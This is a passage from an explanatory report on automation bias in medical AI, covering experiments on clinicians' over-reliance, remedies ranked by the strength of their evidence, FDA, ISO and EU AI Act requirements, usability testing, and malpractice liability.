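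Clinicians who decide before seeing an AI's advice can still abandon right answers. Physicians in Chanda's study did so in 17 of the 48 cases where they were initially right and the model was wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts first made their own estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments, AI advice led them to replace a right judgement with a wrong one 38 times and a wrong judgement with a right one 29 times. Harmful changes were about as common with time pressure as without it, but the resulting errors were larger under pressure. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so deciding first may have prevented many other errors.

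People who have already decided may also ignore good advice. Physicians in Chanda's study kept a wrong answer, or changed to another wrong one, in 36% of cases where the model could have corrected them. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on older diagnostic aids in which suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but helped little afterwards. In the more recent trial by Everett and colleagues, AI helped whether its input came before or after the physicians' own assessment.

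Recording an opinion before seeing the AI's label takes a few seconds for a radiologist who would have read the scan carefully anyway. In a department that bought AI to shorten reading, this step could take up most of the time saved, but it would also provide a record of the physician's initial opinion, which the wrist clinic lacked.

### Training with real failures

Lectures about AI's limits seem to do little to reduce over-trust. In the other part of Rezazade Mehrizi's study, some radiologists watched a video in which experts described the pitfalls of medical AI. Others watched one about its benefits, one about both, or no video. Error rates did not differ significantly among the four groups.

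Experiencing a device's failures may reduce over-trust more than being told that failures happen. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reported an experiment in which engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. The system ran automatically, and when something broke, an aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, it missed two of ten faults for one group but worked perfectly for the other.

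The students then supervised the system for 100 minutes. The aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one.

| Error | Only warned about failures | Also experienced misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the aid's first miss | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked its second miss | 22% | 18% |

By the second miss, the students who had only been warned did about as well as the others, because they too had experienced a failure.

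The students did not apply the lesson to another kind of failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 74% of them ordered the wrong repair, with little difference between the groups. Conversely, in an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, students who experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not monitor the system more when the alarm was silent. Training for the wrist software would therefore need to include both missed fractures and false alarms.

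Checking also did not guarantee the right decision. Of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 20% had looked at all the information needed to reject it. They may not have understood what they saw, in which case they needed more training in the task itself.

The group that had experienced misses looked up about a third more information while the alarm was silent (19.1 items per minute versus 14.4). In a hospital, that extra checking would take time from other work. The experiment was small, with 23 students in the analysis, and it tested them soon after training. Clinicians might return to their old habits after several months with a reliable device. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, published two years later, concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. The experiment suggests, more narrowly, that training can reduce omission errors for a while if it includes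 misses.

### Machines that act

Most of these remedies depend on the user being able to consider an output before anything happens to the patient. With a moving robot or an insulin pump, the user may have to notice a problem and intervene while the machine is acting. Of these experiments, Bahner's simulation comes closest to that situation, and most other ideas come from aviation, driving or airport security.

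**Displays of mode and uncertainty** are meant to prevent mode confusion and warn users before a machine reaches its limits. Airliners have had mode displays for decades, but in 2007 Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens reported that airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator often failed to notice when the automation changed mode. A surgical robot might do better to signal mode changes through the hand controls, which the surgeon is already holding, though that would need testing.

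The evidence is better for showing uncertainty as it changes. In a 2006 experiment by John McGuirl and Sarter, pilots in a simulator used an aid for responding to ice on the aircraft. Those who saw its confidence rise and fall had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability. A navigation system could similarly widen the instrument's icon into a circle when it became less certain of the instrument's position. But the circle would stay small if the patient tracker slipped and the computer didn't detect it.

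**Timed handover** means giving the user enough warning to take control safely. In a 2017 driving simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. SRT-H, the experimental gallbladder robot, averaged about 18 seconds per step, so a surgeon as slow as the slowest drivers would still be taking over when the next step began. A safer robot would stop before any step it could not undo and wait for the surgeon. If it paused for five seconds before all 17 steps, a five-minute procedure would take about a minute and a half longer. However, after hundreds of pauses before correct steps, the surgeon might approve each step without looking.

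Designers can also schedule handovers to keep people alert. In a 1996 flight simulation, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had participants take over the gauges from a program for ten minutes partway through. Participants caught more of the program's failures after it resumed. Similarly, a surgeon could place some stitches by hand between the robot's, which would also preserve the surgeon's skill. If the robot is better at stitching, the surgeon's stitches would be slower or less even.

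**Independent position checks** are already in clinical use. The FDA advises surgeons to touch a known landmark during navigated surgery, which gives them evidence from outside the display. If the patient tracker slips at a random moment and the surgeon checks every ten minutes, the display will be wrong for five minutes on average before the next check. Checking with the same instrument just before working near an artery focuses on the moment when an error would do the most harm. However, this check would not reveal a wrongly drawn artery, and the support for it comes more from engineering than from trials with surgeons.

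**Planted test cases** come from airport security, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tells the screener whether they noticed. A radiology department could do the same with old films that it knows the AI misread, provided it removed them before they reached a patient's record. One planted film per 100 would add about 1% to the workload and show whether readers were still checking. The measure would be imprecise at first, since a reader who caught 40 of 50 planted errors might have a true detection rate from about 66% to 90%.

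It is less clear whether planted cases would improve monitoring. In the original flight simulation, people did not catch a larger share of failures when failures were more frequent, but they did when the program's reliability varied. Planting cases in irregular bursts might therefore work better than planting them at a steady rate. The immediate feedback could also help, as the aid's first miss did in Bahner's experiment. Planting a wrong movement in a robot during an operation would be unsafe, so surgical teams would have to do this in a simulator.

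### Ranking the remedies

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they reduce over-reliance, not by how much they might help.

| Remedy | Strength of the evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Warnings about individual cases | Moderate: a randomised trial with physicians | A test with the AI's own errors, scored separately for right and wrong advice |
| 2. Deciding first, or another forced effort | Moderate: a randomised experiment with lay people | A trial in which clinicians see the advice either before or after deciding |
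| 3. Training with real failures | Limited: a large effect in a small experiment with students | Clinicians, and a test months later |
| 4. Changing confidence displays and scheduled handovers | Limited: simulators for pilots | Tests with surgical robots or pumps |
| 5. Independent position checks | Weak as evidence about users, though already in clinical use | A measure of how often surgeons check and what they catch |
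| 6. Planted test cases | Weak: borrowed from airport security | A trial in a reading room |
| 7. Mode displays | Weak: pilots often overlook them | Designs that users notice without looking for them |

Step-by-step reasoning is not in the table because it improved radiologists' accuracy without clearly reducing how often they followed the AI's errors. Heat maps have been tested in larger clinical studies than anything in the table, and the results give little reason to use them against over-trust. There is less evidence against overall accuracy figures and lectures than against heat maps, but little evidence that they help.

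Touching a landmark ranks low, but it takes a few seconds and would expose some errors that could kill a patient, so a surgeon working beside the carotid artery should do it without waiting for a trial. Forced first decisions have better evidence, but they take time on every case and could make results worse with a very accurate device. A hospital should try them on its own cases before requiring them.

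## What do regulators, standards and courts require?

Manufacturers settle most of these design questions before a hospital buys the device. They should do this through risk management, where over-trust is one of many possible causes of harm. Regulators review part of that work, and a court may examine it after an injury. Few of the rules mention over-trust, even by another name, and hardly any require manufacturers to measure it.

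### Over-trust in a risk analysis

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm. *Risk* is the combination of how probable the harm is and how severe it would be. A risk analysis traces the events that could turn a hazard into an injury. For the wrist software, they might be:

1. **Hazard:** the software labels a broken scaphoid "normal".
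2. **Use error:** the physician signs off the film without searching it.
3. **Hazardous situation:** the patient goes home with an untreated fracture.
4. **Harm:** the bone fails to heal, and the wrist stays painful.

The probability of harm is then

P(wrong output) × P(user accepts it) × P(harm once accepted)

Over-trust raises the middle term. In the earlier example of 100 patients with pain over the scaphoid, the software gave eight false "normal" labels. If the manufacturer assumes that physicians will catch 80% of these, it expects 1.6 patients to go home untreated. If physicians instead accept 75% of them, six patients go home untreated, and the risk is almost four times the estimate although the software is the same. A manufacturer that counts the clinician's review as a safeguard is therefore making an assumption about how much clinicians trust the software, even if it doesn't state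 this in its risk file.

ISO 14971 also ranks the ways of controlling a risk, with safer design first, then protective measures in the device, then safety information and training. Hiding the label until the physician has recorded an opinion would be a design control. A line in the manual telling physicians to verify every label is safety information, the cheapest and lowest-ranked control.

The companion standard on usability, IEC 62366-1, requires manufacturers to identify use errors that could cause harm and to evaluate whether the interface prevents them. Over-trust is easy to overlook in this process because a physician who signs off a false "normal" has still operated the interface correctly. The standard also excludes *abnormal use*, meaning deliberate conduct that violates normal use and that no reasonable interface control could prevent. A manufacturer would find it hard to defend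 classifying skipped checks as abnormal use, because automation complacency is foreseeable and often unintentional, and changes to an interface can reduce it.

AAMI TIR34971, a 2023 report from a US standards body on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, treats over-trust as a hazard that manufacturers should look for, along with problems such as biased data. Under ISO 14971's definition, the hazard is arguably the wrong output, and over-trust makes that output more likely to reach the patient. The label matters less than whether the manufacturer uses evidence to estimate that likelihood. ISO has been developing an international counterpart, ISO/TS 24971-2.

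### Software that escapes FDA review

Five FDA documents bear on over-trust, and they are at very different stages.

| Subject | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Decision-support software | Final guidance, January 2026 |
| Human factors information in submissions | Final guidance, May 2026 |
| AI-enabled devices | Draft, January 2025 |
| Generative AI | Discussion paper, August 2026 |
| Robotically assisted surgery | Draft, September 2026 |

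Even final guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA aims to finalise both drafts and publish draft guidance on generative AI in the 12 months from October 2026.

In the decision-support guidance, automation bias helps to determine whether software counts as a medical device at all. Congress exempted some of this software in 2016. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's summary, lists the four criteria that exempt software must meet:

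- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

The wrist software analyses an image, so it is a device. A language model that suggests diagnoses from a physician's notes might meet all four criteria.

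The FDA considers automation bias when it interprets the last criterion. It notes that the bias can cause errors of commission or omission, and that urgency makes the bias worse because the user has no time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore remains a device. For example, a program that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking and blood tests may avoid FDA oversight, but a program that predicts an event in the next 24 hours may not. Software that makes recommendations to patients or carers also remains a device.

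Cooley objects that the FDA supports its concern with a single aeronautics paper from 2004, published before smartphones were widespread. This criticism of the citation is fair, but later trials with mammograms and language models provide much better evidence that clinicians follow wrong advice. The claim about urgency has weaker support. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, AI advice did not mislead pathology experts more often under time pressure, although their errors were larger.

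A more serious weakness is the assumption that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation will do so and will notice when it is unsound. The FDA recommends that developers meet the last criterion by describing the software's method, data and validation in plain language and pointing out missing information about the patient. But physicians in Chanda's study often gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support the model's wrong one. The FDA says developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to show they meet the criterion. Because exempt software does not go through FDA review, a developer could skip this testing without the agency finding out.

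The 2026 revision also relaxed the FDA's position on software that offers only one recommendation. Cooley explains that under the 2022 guidance, software had to offer more than one option to avoid oversight. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It presumably required several options before because it thought a list leaves more room for judgement. Spitzer's experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since radiologists followed GPT-4's errors more often when it listed five diagnoses than when it gave one.

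### What the FDA asks about users

FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026), which covers all kinds of devices, helps manufacturers decide how much evidence about users to submit, based on risk. The FDA generally expects the newly recommended information in submissions from 1 August 2026. The guidance's examples include a surgical navigation system and an automated controller for type 1 diabetes (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*).

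Manufacturers that modify a device can sometimes submit a written rationale instead of new test results, provided they have objective evidence that the existing risk controls still work. Over-trust could go undetected as a result. Suppose a manufacturer retrains the wrist software and cuts its error rate from 5% to 1% without changing the screen. Physicians may check the software's output less because it has improved, but the manufacturer might still argue that their review is as good a safeguard as before. Only new data about physicians' behaviour would show whether they were checking less.

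The draft on AI-enabled devices comes closest to calling for such data. *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions* (Henry and Forton, 2026) explains that manufacturers should analyse the risks of over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias, and test whether users know when to question or override the output. For a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, manufacturers would test whether clinicians understand what triggered an alert and the AI's confidence level. In some cases, they might also have to compare people using the AI with people using a similar device without it.

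That comparison is the most valuable part, because nobody can measure the harm of bad advice without it. Checking whether users understand an alert is a weaker test, because they may doubt an output and still act on it, as the early-stage residents did.

*FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) describes a 50-page draft that covers system delays, control of the instruments' position, the surgeon's view, labelling and training, among other subjects. When a surgeon supervises a robot, criteria for the machine can limit only part of the danger. In the earlier example, the robot's own stopping time accounted for only 1 mm of the 13 mm the instrument travelled. The FDA scheduled a separate workshop for 2–3 December 2026 on the benefits and risks of robots with autonomous or remote functions.

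### Generative AI

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance, and the agency accepted comments on it until 19 October 2026. It suggests judging risk on two scales. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), one scale runs from software that only informs to software that acts autonomously, and the other measures the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. Covington notes that the FDA has not said how much evidence each level of risk would require.

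In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the scales to probability and severity in ISO 14971. In her reading, harm becomes more probable as a device becomes more autonomous, because people oversee it less. But oversight can disappear without any change in formal autonomy. If physicians accept every recommendation from a system that only advises them, their patients have little more protection than they would with a system that acts alone.

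Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the FDA paper, reports that adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make the FDA treat it as less directive. It also reports that software for patients might count as riskier, because patients cannot check the output.

The FDA proposes testing such devices on ten groups of skills. One group, communication and comprehension, includes automation bias, health literacy and empathy. Manufacturers would then confirm the results using one or more of five methods, most of which could not detect over-trust.

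| Method | Could it reveal over-trust? |
|---|---|
| Running the device on past patients' data | No, because nobody acts on the output |
| Running it in a clinic with its output hidden | No, for the same reason |
| Simulated consultations with actors as patients | Yes, if a real user makes decisions with the device |
| Clinicians grading its output on real cases | No, because they judge the output instead of using it |
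| A prospective study | Yes, if it records how users respond to wrong output |

The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that studies before sale capture only one version of a device and one group of patients. That is a good argument about accuracy, but the suggested monitoring consists of repeating the skills tests, having clinicians review samples of output, and watching for declining performance. These methods could detect a fall in accuracy from 97% to 90%, but they could not show that users had stopped looking at the films.

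### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, unlike the FDA's guidance. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on the output.

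AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment under EU device law, as the wrist software almost certainly would. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties would begin for medical devices on 2 August 2027. The digital omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 August 2028.

Awareness is a modest goal, since most of Bahner's students who had only been warned that the aid could fail still overlooked its first miss. A provider could satisfy a narrow reading of the awareness duty with a paragraph in the manual and a training slide. The duty to make overriding possible requires more of the design, because a stop button only helps if the surgeon has time to press it.

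The Act also requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement could matter more than awareness for the physician with forty people waiting.

### Why usability tests can miss over-trust

A usability test usually examines whether people can operate a device without dangerous mistakes. The FDA's general human factors guidance, which dates from 2016, recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If each of *n* users sees one wrong output and has a probability *p* of accepting it, the chance that at least one of them does so is

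1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that each user accepts the wrong output | Chance of seeing it with 15 users | Users needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.5% | 9 |
| 10% | 79% | 29 |
| 2% | 26% | 149 |
| Any, but the test includes no wrong output | 0% | No number is enough |

In many of the experiments with clinicians, a wrong output misled far more than 10% of participants. A test with fifteen users would therefore often be enough to reveal a problem, provided that it included wrong outputs. If the device works perfectly throughout the test, the manufacturer will learn whether participants can operate it, but not what they do when it fails.

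A test can give false reassurance even if it includes a wrong output. Participants who first saw the device an hour ago and know they are being watched may check it much more carefully than they would after three months of correct labels. And even if none of 15 participants accepts the wrong output, as many as about one in five similar users might still accept it.

Showing each person more errors would give a study more chances to observe over-reliance, but people who see ten errors in an afternoon become suspicious. Fifteen people who each saw ten wrong outputs would provide 150 chances, enough to detect a 2% rate of over-reliance with about 95% probability if every response were independent. At the wrist software's actual error rate of 3%, however, each participant would have to read about 330 films to see ten errors.

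### What a better test would include

Rebecca Mathias and colleagues (2026) wrote a practical guide to these risks for manufacturers and the people who evaluate their products. TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026) describes the seven risks that the guide covers:

- misunderstood output;
- trust that is too high or too low;
- automation bias;
- loss of skill;
- stress from the technology;
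- gradual use for purposes the manufacturer never intended;
- errors after system changes or in different operating modes.

Mathias and colleagues recommend that manufacturers define who will use a device, in what setting, and which tasks belong to the person and which to the system. They also recommend clear output, a good fit with existing work, training where needed, and a safe fallback if the system fails. They kept the advice general so that it could apply to many devices. Taken together with the laboratory evidence, it points to a test with these features:

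1. Participants come from the intended users, including the least experienced, and each knows which part of the task is theirs.
2. They work with the device long enough to get used to its being right, with the interruptions and time limits of a normal shift.
3. The device then makes errors like the ones it makes in practice, including both misses and false alarms.
4. A comparison group works through the same cases without the device.
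5. Testers score responses to right and wrong output separately, so that a design does not pass by making users reject everything.
6. Testers record whether participants examined the evidence as well as what they decided.
7. At some point the device stops working or hands over control, which tests the fallback.

For the wrist software, 60 physicians could each read 100 films, three of them with wrong labels, which would give 180 responses to wrong labels. If physicians accepted 30% of the wrong labels, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way, or somewhat more because the same physician's decisions tend to be similar. At a minute per film, the test would take 100 hours of physicians' time, not counting the comparison group. This is expensive for a small company but cheap compared with most clinical trials.

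Tests done before a device is sold cannot show what happens after a year of use. Mathias and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to keep monitoring for misuse and over-reliance after a device goes on sale, and to tell users clearly when the system changes. This would fill the gap in the FDA's monitoring ideas, but it requires better measures than how often users agree with the device. Mathias and colleagues based their guide on existing standards, published research and discussions with experts, and have not yet tested it in pilot projects with real devices.

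### The legal risk of disagreeing

A clinician who has learned to question a device must also consider how disagreeing with it would look in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on experiments that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues ran with mock jurors.

Their first study, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, had more than 1,300 participants, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Cheng and Shroff (2025) note in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* that all were eligible for jury duty in the United States. Each participant considered a malpractice case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a CT scan. The bleed caused irreversible brain damage, and the patient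 with cancer died. The researchers varied what the AI had found and whether participants learned how often it made mistakes.

The radiologist missed the problem in every version of the two cases. When the AI had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Participants sided with the patient less often when the AI had also missed the problem, so the radiologist was at less legal risk when the AI had made the same mistake.

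If the wrist software reports a fracture, a physician has a legal reason to order another scan even when the film looks normal. Patients then go through the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary tests. If the software reports no fracture, the physician has some legal protection for agreeing and less reason to search for one it missed. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said radiologists have an incentive to go along with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high".

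Jurors blamed the radiologist less when they knew the AI's error rate. They were right to, because most of an AI's flags can be false when few scans contain a bleed. Suppose 2% of scans contain a bleed, and the AI flags 90% of those and 10% of the others. Among 1,000 scans, it would flag 18 with a bleed and 98 without, so about 84% of its flags would be false. A radiologist who rejected a flag would usually be right, but only the cases in which the radiologist was wrong would reach a jury.

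A second study by the group tested whether the order of work affects how people judge the radiologist. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 participants read about the same missed brain bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when they read the scan once, compared with 53% when they read it twice. If the groups were about equal in size, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points.

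Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result is also one of the better-supported remedies for over-reliance, so the safer practice may also bring a legal benefit. The study could not show whether jurors valued the independent first opinion or just the extra effort. A radiologist who read the scan twice after seeing the AI's result might have impressed them equally.

These participants read short summaries of invented cases. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, which could weaken or strengthen the effect. Most malpractice claims settle out of court, but lawyers negotiate with a jury's likely reaction in mind, so the effect could also influence settlements.

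### The legal risk of agreeing

A clinician cannot escape responsibility just by following a device's recommendation. Malpractice liability depends on whether the physician met the standard of care, roughly what a competent colleague would have done. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* describes a legal analysis of eight scenarios, which concluded that physicians would face liability only if they departed from that standard. On this view, a physician who gives an unusual drug dose because AI recommended it could be liable if the patient is harmed, while one who ignores the AI and gives the usual dose is protected even if the AI was right.

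That rule favours caution about AI, whereas the pressure in Bernstein's experiments was to follow it. But the cases differ. A radiologist who misses a bleed has arguably already fallen below the standard of care, and the AI's flag makes the lapse look worse. A physician choosing a dose has an accepted alternative to the AI's advice. As AI becomes routine, consulting it and taking its warnings seriously may become part of the standard of care, which would narrow the difference.

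Mock jurors were also more lenient towards physicians who followed AI than the legal analysis would suggest. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* describes an earlier experiment in which US adults judged a physician who chose a chemotherapy dose with advice from AI. Stremitzer, one of the researchers, said that the threat of liability from following the AI was smaller than might be expected. Together with Bernstein's results, this suggests that jurors may give physicians a stronger incentive to follow AI than the formal rule does.

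Bettelheim cites experts who see few precedents for how AI affects malpractice liability, and the lawsuits over the TruDi navigation system were unresolved in early 2026. Researchers at Johns Hopkins have argued that too much responsibility shifts to physicians because people assume physicians control how the technology works in practice. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* calls the physicians' position "no-win", since they must rely on opaque tools and are held fully responsible for the outcome.

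The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, assigned separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations in a brief covered by *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). Later in November 2026, it called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients, according to *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). The AMA also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance.

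The details of such a law would affect how much clinicians check the AI's output. A manufacturer that has to pay for injuries has more reason to test for over-trust. But a law that protected physicians who followed a wrong output, and not those who overruled a right one, would give physicians another reason to defer to the AI. Mandatory disclosure of error rates seems less likely to backfire, because a radiologist sued for rejecting a flag could show the jury how often the AI is wrong.
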